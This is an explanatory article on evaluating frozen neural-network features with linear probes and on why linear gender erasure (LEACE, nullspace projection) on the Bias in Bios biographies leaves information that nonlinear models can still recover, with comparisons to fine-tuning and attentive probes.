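# Linear evaluation of learned features, and why linear debiasing does not carry over to nonlinear models

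## Frozen features, linear probes and the removal of unwanted information

A neural network that processes text or images turns each input into a list of numbers before it produces an answer. Researchers call this list the features, or representation, of the input, and the network that computes it the encoder. The list has a fixed length. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers whether a passage has ten words or two hundred. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also used a DeepSeek model that produces 4,096. A model that takes these numbers as input in place of the raw text is called a downstream model. It may be a one-line formula or the remaining layers of a large network.

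Training adjusts an encoder's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. An encoder is frozen once its weights no longer change. Much practical work starts from frozen encoders because retraining a large network is expensive and many users cannot access its weights (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*).

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features to predict a label. Researchers use probes to measure how good the features are and to check that unwanted information, such as a person's gender, has been removed from them. Some methods now use a direct formula to remove all the information a linear probe could use. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives when the downstream model is nonlinear.

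### Biographies, professions and gender

The usual test case comes from online recruiting. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a registered nurse", kept the twenty-eight most common occupations, and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. The gender label is binary, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Professors form the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers the smallest, with 1,406.

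The task is to predict a person's profession from their biography without its first sentence. In one example, the remaining text mentions a degree with honours in 1998 and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support, and the correct output is "nurse". Below, X is the feature vector that the encoder computes for a biography, Y is the profession (the task label), and Z is gender (the concept to remove).

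The results for surgeons show the reason for removing gender information. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used the words in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up just 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on that classifier would worsen the existing imbalance.

Text can still reveal a person's gender after the obvious words are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what was left. Their sample had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so guessing would have scored 50%. A linear classifier based on which words were present reached 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%, helped by words like "husband" and "mother". So many ordinary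 words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible, which is one reason to edit the features instead of the text.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) lists Bias in Bios among three standard benchmarks for concept erasure, which means editing features so that nobody can predict a concept from them. The dataset suits this purpose because every biography is labelled with both gender and profession, and the two are correlated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so an edit that removes gender may also make profession harder to predict. An erasure method therefore needs low leakage (how well a new probe still predicts gender) and high utility (how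 well a classifier still predicts profession).

Figures sometimes differ slightly between papers. The full original release is no longer public, and Saillenfest and Lemberger used a later version with 399,423 biographies. They describe it as about 98% of the original, though it contains slightly more biographies than the published total for the original. Men make up a little under 54% of the later versions.

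### Flat and curved boundaries

A linear classifier computes a score

b + w·x = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x is the feature vector with its d entries, w holds one weight for each entry, and b is a constant. A positive score might mean "woman" and a negative one "man". With only two features, each biography is a dot on a sheet of paper, and the dots with a score of exactly zero lie on a straight line. With three features the boundary is a flat plane, and with 768 it is the equivalent of a plane in that many dimensions. It never bends. To choose among twenty-eight professions the classifier computes twenty-eight such scores, b + Wx, and converts them into probabilities. Logistic regression is the commonest classifier of this kind.

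Nonlinear classifiers, such as small neural networks, kernel machines and boosted decision trees, can draw curved boundaries. Suppose the dots for men cluster in the middle of the sheet and the dots for women form a ring around them. A circle separates the two groups perfectly, but no straight line does. Linear and nonlinear classifiers receive the same information about gender here, and they differ only in the boundaries they can draw.

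Training a classifier means choosing b and w to minimize a loss, a measure of error, on a set of examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 99%, the loss on that example is about 0.01. If 53.5% of the biographies in a collection describe men, the best prediction that ignores the features is to give every biography a 53.5% chance of describing a man, which has an average loss of about 0.69.

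Cross-entropy is also a convex loss, which means that the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the two losses. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that training a linear probe therefore has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. When a properly trained linear probe performs poorly, the reason is usually that no linear classifier does well on those features, rather than that training failed.

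A probe's accuracy has to be measured on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. With hundreds or thousands of features, a probe can partly memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them would overstate how useful the features are for new ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues held out a quarter of their biographies for testing.

### Measuring features and correcting them

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because a probe measures an encoder's features without changing the encoder. They fitted one to the features at each layer of an image classifier and blocked the probes' gradients from flowing back into the network.

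*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear probe, a logistic regression, to predict profession from frozen BERT features of the biographies. The probe got 79.3% of professions right, while always answering "professor" would get about 30%. The features evidently carry a lot of information about profession, in a form that a very simple model can use. Image researchers also use linear probes to rank encoders. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of scoring 26 image models, including linear probing and fine-tuning, which also updates the encoder's weights. Among the scores computed on the models' original training dataset, linear probing best predicted, on average, how the models would rank on eleven other datasets.

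A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict a label from the features, which is different from how much information the features hold about it. That total is called mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero only when the features and the label are statistically independent, and it does not depend on how hard the label is to extract. Alain and Bengio explain the difference with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a printout of the file's raw code. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person in danger could use only the picture. Similarly, a later layer of a network cannot hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it, yet linear probes generally did better on the later layers. Usable information, a more recent measure, counts only what a chosen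 family of predictors can extract.

Unlike probing, correcting features changes them. An erasure method replaces each vector x with an edited vector r(x), and all later steps use r(x). Akbari and colleagues call a method post-hoc if it edits the vectors and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, unlike methods that fine-tune the encoder. To test the edit, researchers train a new probe to predict gender from r(x), and they count the edit as a success if the probe does no better than chance.

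Chance accuracy here is usually the share of the larger class, so a gender probe on the biographies has to beat about 54% rather than 50%. Some studies instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman higher than a randomly chosen man. It equals 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the mix of men and women.

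When a probe is used to measure the quality of features, a high score is direct evidence that a linear model can predict the label, such as profession. When a probe is used to check that gender has been removed, a low score shows only that one classifier, from one family and trained on one sample, could not predict gender. Concluding that the features are safe to give to another model requires assuming that the other model can extract nothing the probe could not. Simai and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that too little erasure "can give a false sense of protection". To address this problem, Akbari and colleagues train several nonlinear probes on the edited features and report the highest accuracy among them. This is a harder test than a single linear probe, but it still covers only the probes they tried.

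### Why passing the linear test proves so little

The gap between the inspector and the eventual user would matter less if the linear test were an independent check on linear erasure. It is not. To see why takes two more terms. The mean of a feature is its average value over a group. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no linear trend between them. Write Z = 1 for a woman and Z = 0 for a man. Then for each feature Xᵢ

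Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = P(Z = 1) · (mean of Xᵢ among women − mean of Xᵢ overall)

so the covariance is zero exactly when women and men have the same mean on that feature.

The average of a linear score b + w·x among women is b plus the dot product of w and the women's mean vector, and likewise for men. If the two mean vectors are equal, the average scores are equal too, for every choice of b and w. Individual scores still vary around that average, but with a convex loss this variation can only add to the expected error. No linear predictor can therefore do better than ignoring the features and giving everyone the same answer. Belrose and colleagues proved this and also the converse, that if no linear predictor can beat a constant answer under any convex loss, the class means must be equal.

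Their method, LEACE, edits the features just enough to make the means equal. A linear probe trained on the result is bound to fail, apart from small errors from estimating the means on a finite sample. The test can therefore reveal a bug in the code or too small a sample, but not anything that linear erasure leaves behind by design. This circularity is easier to see in an older method, iterative nullspace projection, because its stopping rule is the same as the test. As Holsteg and colleagues describe it, the procedure trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept.

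Researchers had good reasons to aim for linear removal. Holsteg and colleagues recount that earlier methods, which trained an encoder against a neural-network adversary, turned out not to remove the concept, and that many researchers then took up linear removal as a more tractable aim. The linear subspace hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts along a limited set of directions, gave them some theoretical support. Linear removal also gives a guarantee for linear downstream models. For example, a logistic regression for profession will give women and men the same average score for "surgeon" on the data used to fit the edit. The edit also did little harm to profession accuracy, which fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% in the experiment by Belrose and colleagues, while a logistic regression for gender dropped to chance.

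But many downstream models are not linear, and these can often separate groups that have equal means. The ring of women and the central cluster of men have the same mean, for example, but a circle separates them. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how much this matters for real features. They trained small neural networks to predict gender from BERT's features for the biographies, before and after LEACE, and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy was 99.4% before LEACE and 98.6% after it, compared with 53.5% for chance.

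## How linear evaluation is run and what a high score shows

Alain and Bengio attached probes to the layers of an image classifier to follow how its features developed. Computer vision researchers later used probes as a benchmark for encoders trained by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. For instance, a network may have to fill in a hidden part of a picture. Such an encoder is not trained to predict class labels, so researchers measure classification accuracy by training a linear probe on its frozen features. Marks and colleagues surveyed 23 self-supervised methods published between 2016 and 2024 and listed 18 whose developers ran a linear probe on the encoder's own training dataset.

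### The procedure and the choices in it

Oh and Lee (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Supervision in Asymmetric Non-Contrastive Learning*, use a typical recipe, which they take from Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and others. They freeze the encoder and compute features for every image, cropped at the centre, without the random distortions common in encoder training. They then set some of the training images aside for validation. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, this leaves 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for the final test. On the training images they fit logistic regressions that minimize

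average cross-entropy + λ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets how heavily large weights count against the probe. They choose λ on the validation images, refit the probe on all 50,000 images, and report its accuracy on the test images, which had no influence on any earlier choice.

Several of these steps can change the score a lot, starting with the choice of layer to take features from. Most researchers use the encoder's last layer, leaving out any extra layers used only for training. Probes on earlier layers usually score lower. The features also have to form a single vector. A vision transformer, a common type of image encoder, cuts a picture into square patches and computes a vector for each, plus a summary vector called the CLS token. The probe can use the CLS token or the average of the patch vectors.

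Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared the summary vector and the patch average of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer. They used probes to predict the positions of people and animals in simple computer-drawn scenes. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average position. The summary vector gave a mean R² of 0.88 and the patch average 0.82. The patch average did better on the small animals (0.91 against 0.87) but much worse on the larger people (0.77 against 0.89).

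The next choice is whether to normalise the features, which means rescaling each one to a common mean and spread. This matters because the penalty grows with the size of the weights. If one feature varies a tenth as much as another, it needs ten times the weight to move the score equally, which incurs a hundred times the penalty. Marks and colleagues found that normalisation greatly raised probe accuracy for encoders with unscaled features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and made no difference for others, such as DINO. A ranking of encoders made without normalisation would therefore partly reflect the scale of their features.

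The penalty λ can distort a comparison in the same way. Kutluozen and colleagues compared DINOv3 with an untrained copy, a network of the same design that still had its random starting weights. The untrained copy's features had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a fixed penalty affected them far more. With a fixed penalty, the mean R² on the summary vector was 0.33 for the untrained copy and 0.88 for the trained encoder. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeats the validation step on several different splits, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91. More than half of the apparent benefit of training had therefore come from the fixed penalty. Cross-validation also reversed the ranking of the two kinds of pooling, with the patch average scoring 0.93 and the summary vector 0.91.

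A probe's score also depends on how accuracy is averaged and which labels are used. Plain accuracy gives large classes more weight, while mean per-class accuracy weights every class equally. A classifier that calls everyone in the biographies a professor has a plain accuracy of about 30% but a mean per-class accuracy of 1 in 28, or 3.6%. To test the effect of labels, Oh and Lee trained one encoder on CIFAR-10 images without labels (SimCLR) and another with the ten class labels (SupCon). Training with labels raised linear probe accuracy on those ten classes from 89.6% to 95.2%, but lowered it on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 from 56.4% to 53.8%. A high score on one set of labels may therefore not carry over to another.

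Scores from different papers are hard to compare because these choices vary between papers. Marks and colleagues therefore used one typical configuration for all their encoders. The rank correlation between linear probe scores and performance on the eleven other datasets was 0.85, averaged over several ways of measuring that performance. The scores predicted the order of the encoders but not their accuracy on a new dataset, and they predicted less well when the new images differed in style, such as drawings instead of photographs.

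### From a score to usable information

Accuracy depends only on whether the probe's top guess is right, so it ignores how confident the probe was. Cross-entropy takes the probabilities into account, and it leads to a precise definition of what a probe can extract. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, set out this definition, which they credit to Xu and colleagues (2020). Choose a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and write q(z | x) for the probability that a predictor q gives to label z when the features are x. Then

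H_V(Z) = the lowest average of −log q(z) for predictors that ignore the features

H_V(Z | X) = the lowest average of −log q(z | x) for predictors that use them

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. For logistic regression, H_V(Z) is the entropy of the labels, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any linear probe can reach.

Suppose that half of a collection of biographies describe women. The entropy of gender is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). If a linear probe has a loss of 0.45 on held-out biographies, the estimate of usable information is 0.693 − 0.45 = 0.243 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 0.35 bits, out of a possible one bit. The probe's geometric average probability for the correct gender is about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better-fitted linear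 probe might reach a lower loss, so apart from sampling error in the test set, 0.35 bits is a lower bound on what linear probes can extract.

Probes with equal accuracy can give very different estimates of usable information. A probe that is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% probability to its prediction has a loss of 0.50, which gives an estimate of 0.19 nats. If it assigns 99% instead, at the same accuracy, its loss rises to 0.93 and the estimate becomes negative. True usable information cannot be negative, since a predictor can always ignore the features. A negative estimate is a sign that the probe is overconfident, often because it has overfitted its training data.

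If the predictor family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, which processing cannot increase. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this limit does not generally hold for smaller families. A layer that turns a curved boundary into a flat one makes more information available to a linear probe, so later layers can score higher than earlier ones.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

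A linear probe with many features can separate a small sample perfectly even if the labels are meaningless. With d features it has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the constant b. Take d + 1 examples, give each a target tᵢ of +1 or −1 in any pattern, and require

b + w·xᵢ = tᵢ for every example i

This is a system of d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. It has a solution whenever the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. So with BERT's 768 features, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any 769 biographies in general position, even if their gender labels are random.

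Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points in general position with two labels, the number that a linear classifier can separate is

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N is 2(d + 1), this is exactly half of all labellings. For BERT that is 1,538 biographies, and well beyond that number almost no random labelling is separable.

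On some real benchmarks, a linear probe can fit the training set perfectly whatever the encoder has learned. Oh and Lee train their final probe for the Flowers dataset on 2,040 images, and their ResNet-50 encoder produces 2,048 features. Because there are fewer images than features, some linear probe fits all 102 flower classes without error, provided the feature vectors are in general position. That guarantee does not extend to new images, so their best encoder's score of 91.1% on 6,149 separate test images is evidence of what the encoder learned.

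The weight penalty also limits memorisation. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) train their linear probes with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, so that high accuracy will reflect structure in the features.

Testing on held-out data does not catch every kind of memorisation, because the same items can occur in both the training and the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks for this problem. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's features. For the control task, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with each word. The words recur in the test sentences, so this memorisation also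 raises the held-out score. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe may have learned the task on its own, using the features mainly to identify words.

### Random features can also score well

A control task changes the labels and keeps the encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the labels and asking how well an encoder that had learned nothing would score. Their starting point is a known result about random features. Suppose the features are d functions of the input, drawn at random, such as cosine waves with random frequencies. Let K be the largest value that any of these functions can take, ignoring sign. Let Z consist of k numbers, such as the coordinates of objects in a picture, and suppose each can be written as a weighted average over all the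 functions that might have been drawn, where the mean square of the weights is at most R². Smooth quantities have a small R, and abruptly varying ones a large R. If

d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear map from the random features to Z whose expected squared error is at most ε.

The proof replaces the average over all possible functions with the average over the d functions drawn. The mean of d independent draws has an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d, so the total over k quantities is at most kK²R²/d. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives the bound. So with enough features, any sufficiently smooth quantity has a linear readout even if the encoder has learned nothing. The result does not guarantee that a probe fitted to a limited sample will find that readout, or show whether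 several hundred features are enough in practice.

A high probe score is therefore compatible with two very different arrangements of the features. Kutluozen and colleagues write the features as

X = μ + AZ + ε

where μ is a constant vector, the matrix A turns the factors Z into feature values, and ε is everything in the features that has no linear relation to Z. If AZ accounts for most of the variance, they call the encoder a linear world model of Z. In the other arrangement, which they compare to a kernel machine, a probe can still read off Z exactly, but nearly all the variance is in ε. They propose three measurements to tell these apart.

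The first, reverse predictivity, predicts the features from the factors. Its R² is the share of the features' total variance that AZ accounts for. If two of 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance are the factors themselves, the ordinary, forward probe has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.02. A linear function of r independent factors varies in at most r dimensions, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the features' r leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Dividing by this limit makes encoders easier to compare.

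The second measurement, spectral concentration, keeps only those r leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and computes how much of each is linear in the factors. It is high when the main directions of the features correspond to the factors. The third measurement, transfer, is how well a probe fitted under one condition, such as one style of drawing, performs under another.

Low scores on these measurements rule out a linear world model, but high scores do not establish one. An encoder may score low even if it represents a factor faithfully along a curve, because reverse predictivity and spectral concentration measure only linear relations.

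### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measurements on a problem where they knew the right answer. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the results to a small neural network. They left one version of the network at its random starting weights and trained two others to output the original numbers through a linear readout, one with weight decay and one without.

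The untrained network reached a forward R² of about 1 with roughly 100 features, so beyond that point an ordinary probe could not be used to distinguish it from the trained networks. With 1,024 features, both trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. For the untrained network it was about 0.2. The researchers attribute the higher reverse R² with weight decay to the same scale effect that distorts probe comparisons. Reading the answer from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, which weight decay penalises, so training moves the answer into the directions with the most variance. In their plots, the features of the network with weight decay lay on a flat plane, while those of the untrained network lay on a saddle-shaped surface.

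The other two measurements separated the networks less clearly at this size. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained network and nearly 1 for the trained ones. A probe fitted near the centre of the range transferred to the edges almost as well on the wide untrained network as on the trained ones.

### What the measurements found in trained image encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues built a dataset called SVG-World to test real encoders. It has 10,000 scenes, each drawn in two styles, one set underwater and one in the Wild West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probe predicts their positions, which are twelve numbers in all. The table shows their results for six vision transformers and an older convolutional network, ResNet-50. The first figure in each cell is for the trained encoder and the second for an untrained copy. Transfer is the correlation between predicted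 and true positions when a probe trained on one style is tested on the other.

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
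| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

All six trained transformers beat their untrained copies on the forward probe, so a few hundred random features could not match a trained transformer. But the trained transformers' reverse R² was at most 0.26, far from a linear world model. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger encoders predicted positions better, but positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. A general-purpose encoder has to represent many other things, so the smaller share is not necessarily a defect.

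In the ResNet-50 row, the untrained network had a slightly higher forward score than the trained one. A linear regression on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, scored higher still, with an R² of 0.995. A high forward score on this task is therefore no evidence that an encoder has learned anything about position. The pixel result also limits what can be concluded from reverse predictivity, because raw pixels reached 0.42 of their ceiling, more than any of the six transformers with the summary vector.

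Results on other datasets were mixed. On 20,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceilings, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untrained copies. On dSprites, whose still images each show one simple shape on a plain background, trained DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than its untrained copy (0.42 against 0.16) but a much lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained network's features varied along only about two directions there, and these mostly followed the factors. On 3D Shapes, the result depended on how the researchers coded cyclic factors. DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than its untrained copy's when they coded these factors as points on a circle, but 0.08 higher when they coded them as plain ordered numbers.

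All of these encoders process images, so the experiments don't show how much of the variance in BERT's features is due to gender, no matter how accurately a probe predicts gender from them.

### Decodable information and information the model uses

A high score does not show that the network that produced the features, or any model that takes them as input, uses the information the probe found. For example, a profession classifier might have twenty-eight weight vectors, all perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to predict gender. Moving a biography's features along that direction would change the probe's output but none of the profession scores.

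Chou and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, some of which had wrong labels, and then fitted a new linear probe to its last layer of features. Measured against the correct labels, the probe was more accurate than the network itself on both training and test images. The network's own output layer is also linear and takes the same features, so it could have used the same information, but training on the wrong labels had given it different weights. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, for instance by editing the features and measuring how the output changes.

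### The case for linear probes

Linear probes are still a reasonable choice. They take little enough compute to run on every encoder and layer of interest. Kutluozen and colleagues computed features for 20,000 images with both a trained encoder and its untrained copy in less than three minutes on one graphics processor, and fitted the probes on ordinary processors. Results are also easy to compare, because everyone who fits a linear probe properly with the same features, data and penalty gets the same result. The score of a neural-network probe also depends on its size, its random starting weights and how long it trains.

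The strongest reason to use linear probes is that they can compute so little. A large neural network given the text of a biography could learn to recognise gender by itself, so its success would reveal little about the encoder. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the features it receives. If the points for women form a ring around the points for men, the probe cannot compute the distance from the centre, so it succeeds only if an earlier step has made that distance available. The pixel result shows that what a probe needs is sometimes already available in the raw input. Running the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much of the score to credit to training.

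Linear probes also match the way networks produce their answers. Chou and colleagues point out that most common architectures for images and text end in a linear layer. This layer could directly use any information that a linear probe can extract from the last features.

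## What a low linear score leaves hidden

Suppose an encoder produces only two features, x₁ and x₂. Each is either +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. Let Z be 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ. The product x₁x₂ is then +1 when Z = 1 and −1 when Z = 0, so it determines Z exactly. The features therefore have one bit of mutual information with Z, but a linear probe can use none of it.

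The two points with Z = 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the two points with Z = 0. Because the class means are equal, no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. The best constant prediction gives each label probability one half and has a cross-entropy of log 2, so the linear usable information is log 2 − log 2 = 0.

Other routine checks miss the concept too. Each feature on its own is independent of Z, so checking the features one at a time doesn't reveal the concept, and every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Accuracy can be above chance, since the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive only at (1, 1) and so classifies three of the four points correctly. But its large error on the fourth point raises its cross-entropy to 1.00, well above log 2 (0.69), so training a probe on cross-entropy would never produce this score.

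A neural network with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear layer can separate the two cases. The next layer of an encoder or a downstream model could do the same.

### Encoders that change places after fine-tuning

Nobody knows the mutual information between BERT's features and gender, or between an image encoder's features and the class of an image. Researchers have instead compared linear probes with fine-tuning, which trains the encoder's own weights along with the classifier. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) did this for a range of encoders on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. The tasks included recognising flowers and pets, reading medical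 scans, and judging distances in a driver's view of the road. An encoder trained on all the labels of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, averaged 65.6% after fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear probe.

The gap between linear-probe and fine-tuning scores varied enough between encoders to change their ranking. With a linear probe, the discriminator of the generative model Cond-BigGAN scored 43.3% and beat two self-supervised encoders, one trained to solve jigsaw puzzles and the other to predict the relative positions of image patches. After fine-tuning, both clearly beat the discriminator. Encoders trained on a tenth of the ImageNet labels plus a self-supervised task trailed the fully supervised encoder by 4 to 5 points with a linear probe, but by only 1 to 2 after fine-tuning. The two methods agreed least on specialised tasks, such as medical images, and on tasks about the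 structure of a scene.

Masked autoencoders are a well-known example of linear probing and fine-tuning ranking models differently. They learn by reconstructing the missing pixels of an image after most of its patches, typically 75%, are hidden. The main alternative at the time was contrastive learning, as in MoCo v3, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of an image similar features and other images different ones. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists linear-probe scores for ViT-B networks of 76.7% for MoCo v3 and 68.0% for the masked autoencoder. Fine-tuning reversed the order. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), Kaiming He and colleagues report fine-tuned ViT-B scores of 83.2% for MoCo v3 and 83.6% for the masked autoencoder. For the larger ViT-L, the scores were 84.1% and 85.9%.

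The same team varied the depth of the decoder, the part of the network that fills in the missing pixels and that they discard after training. With a decoder one block deep, the encoder scored 65.5% with a linear probe and 84.8% after fine-tuning. With eight blocks it scored 73.5% and 84.9%, so the deeper decoder raised the linear score by eight points but barely changed the fine-tuned score. Their explanation is that a shallow decoder forces the encoder's last layers to specialise in reconstruction, which makes them less suited to recognition, and that fine-tuning can undo this.

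Fine-tuning changes the features, so a fine-tuned score may reflect information from earlier layers or new learning, as well as nonlinear information in the original features. Kaiming He and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by tuning only the end of the encoder. Training only the last of the 24 blocks raised accuracy from the linear probe's 73.5% to 81.0%. Training only half of that block, a small two-layer network, gave 79.1%. They describe this as essentially a nonlinear classifier on frozen features. Much of the gap between the linear and fine-tuned scores therefore came from information already present near the end of the encoder in a form that the linear probe could not use.

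Linear evaluation seems to predict fine-tuned accuracy much better when the encoders have more in common. In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) trained thirteen ResNets of different depths and widths with one contrastive method, SimCLRv2. Linear probe accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 79.8% and fine-tuned accuracy from 76.3% to 83.1%, and the encoders ranked in the same order on both measures apart from a few swaps between close neighbours. When encoders differ only in size, one with higher linear probe accuracy also tends to be a better starting point for fine-tuning, but this does not justify using linear evaluation to compare a contrastive encoder with one trained to fill in missing pixels.

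Marks and colleagues dispute that the training method explains why some encoders fine-tune better than their linear scores predict. Among their 26 encoders, vision transformers had higher fine-tuned accuracy than their linear scores would predict. Two methods available for both architectures, DINO and MoCo v3, were below the trend with a ResNet but above it with a transformer. Most masked-image encoders are transformers, so an effect of the architecture could be mistaken for an effect of the method. But architecture cannot fully explain the differences, because the reversal between MoCo v3 and the masked autoencoder occurred within a single architecture. Marks and colleagues also give a reason not to treat the fine-tuned ranking as the true one. Fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet predicted fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets less well than linear-probe accuracy did, and accuracy after fine-tuning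 on a tenth of the ImageNet labels predicted it best.

### Attentive probes

Fine-tuning is expensive for large encoders, so vision researchers have increasingly turned to probes that are stronger than a linear classifier but still leave the encoder frozen. The commonest is the attentive probe. Masked autoencoders never train a summary of the whole image, so what identifies a bird may sit in a few patches, which the plain average of the patch vectors dilutes. An attentive probe instead learns which patches to weight. In the version that *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) proposes, the patch vectors are p₁ to p_N and the probe learns a query vector u. It computes

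aᵢ = exp(u·pᵢ) / [exp(u·p₁) + … + exp(u·p_N)]

y = W(a₁p₁ + … + a_N p_N)

where W is a learned matrix. With u = 0 all patches get equal weight and the result is the ordinary average. The probe uses several queries, usually 32, and passes all the pooled vectors to a linear classifier. The last step is linear, but the weights aᵢ themselves depend on the features, so the probe as a whole is nonlinear.

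The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent for some of the encoders in that study. The fine-tuned figures come from the encoders' original papers, which used somewhat different settings.

| Encoder | Type of training | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | masked images | 47.4 | 64.6 | 80.6 |
| MAE, ViT-B | masked images | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L | masked images | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
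| CAPI, ViT-L | masked images | 81.5 | 83.6 | – |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | matching altered copies | 74.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B | matching altered copies | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | images with captions | 82.3 | 83.4 | – |
| DiT, ViT-XL | image generation | 32.7 | 57.0 | – |

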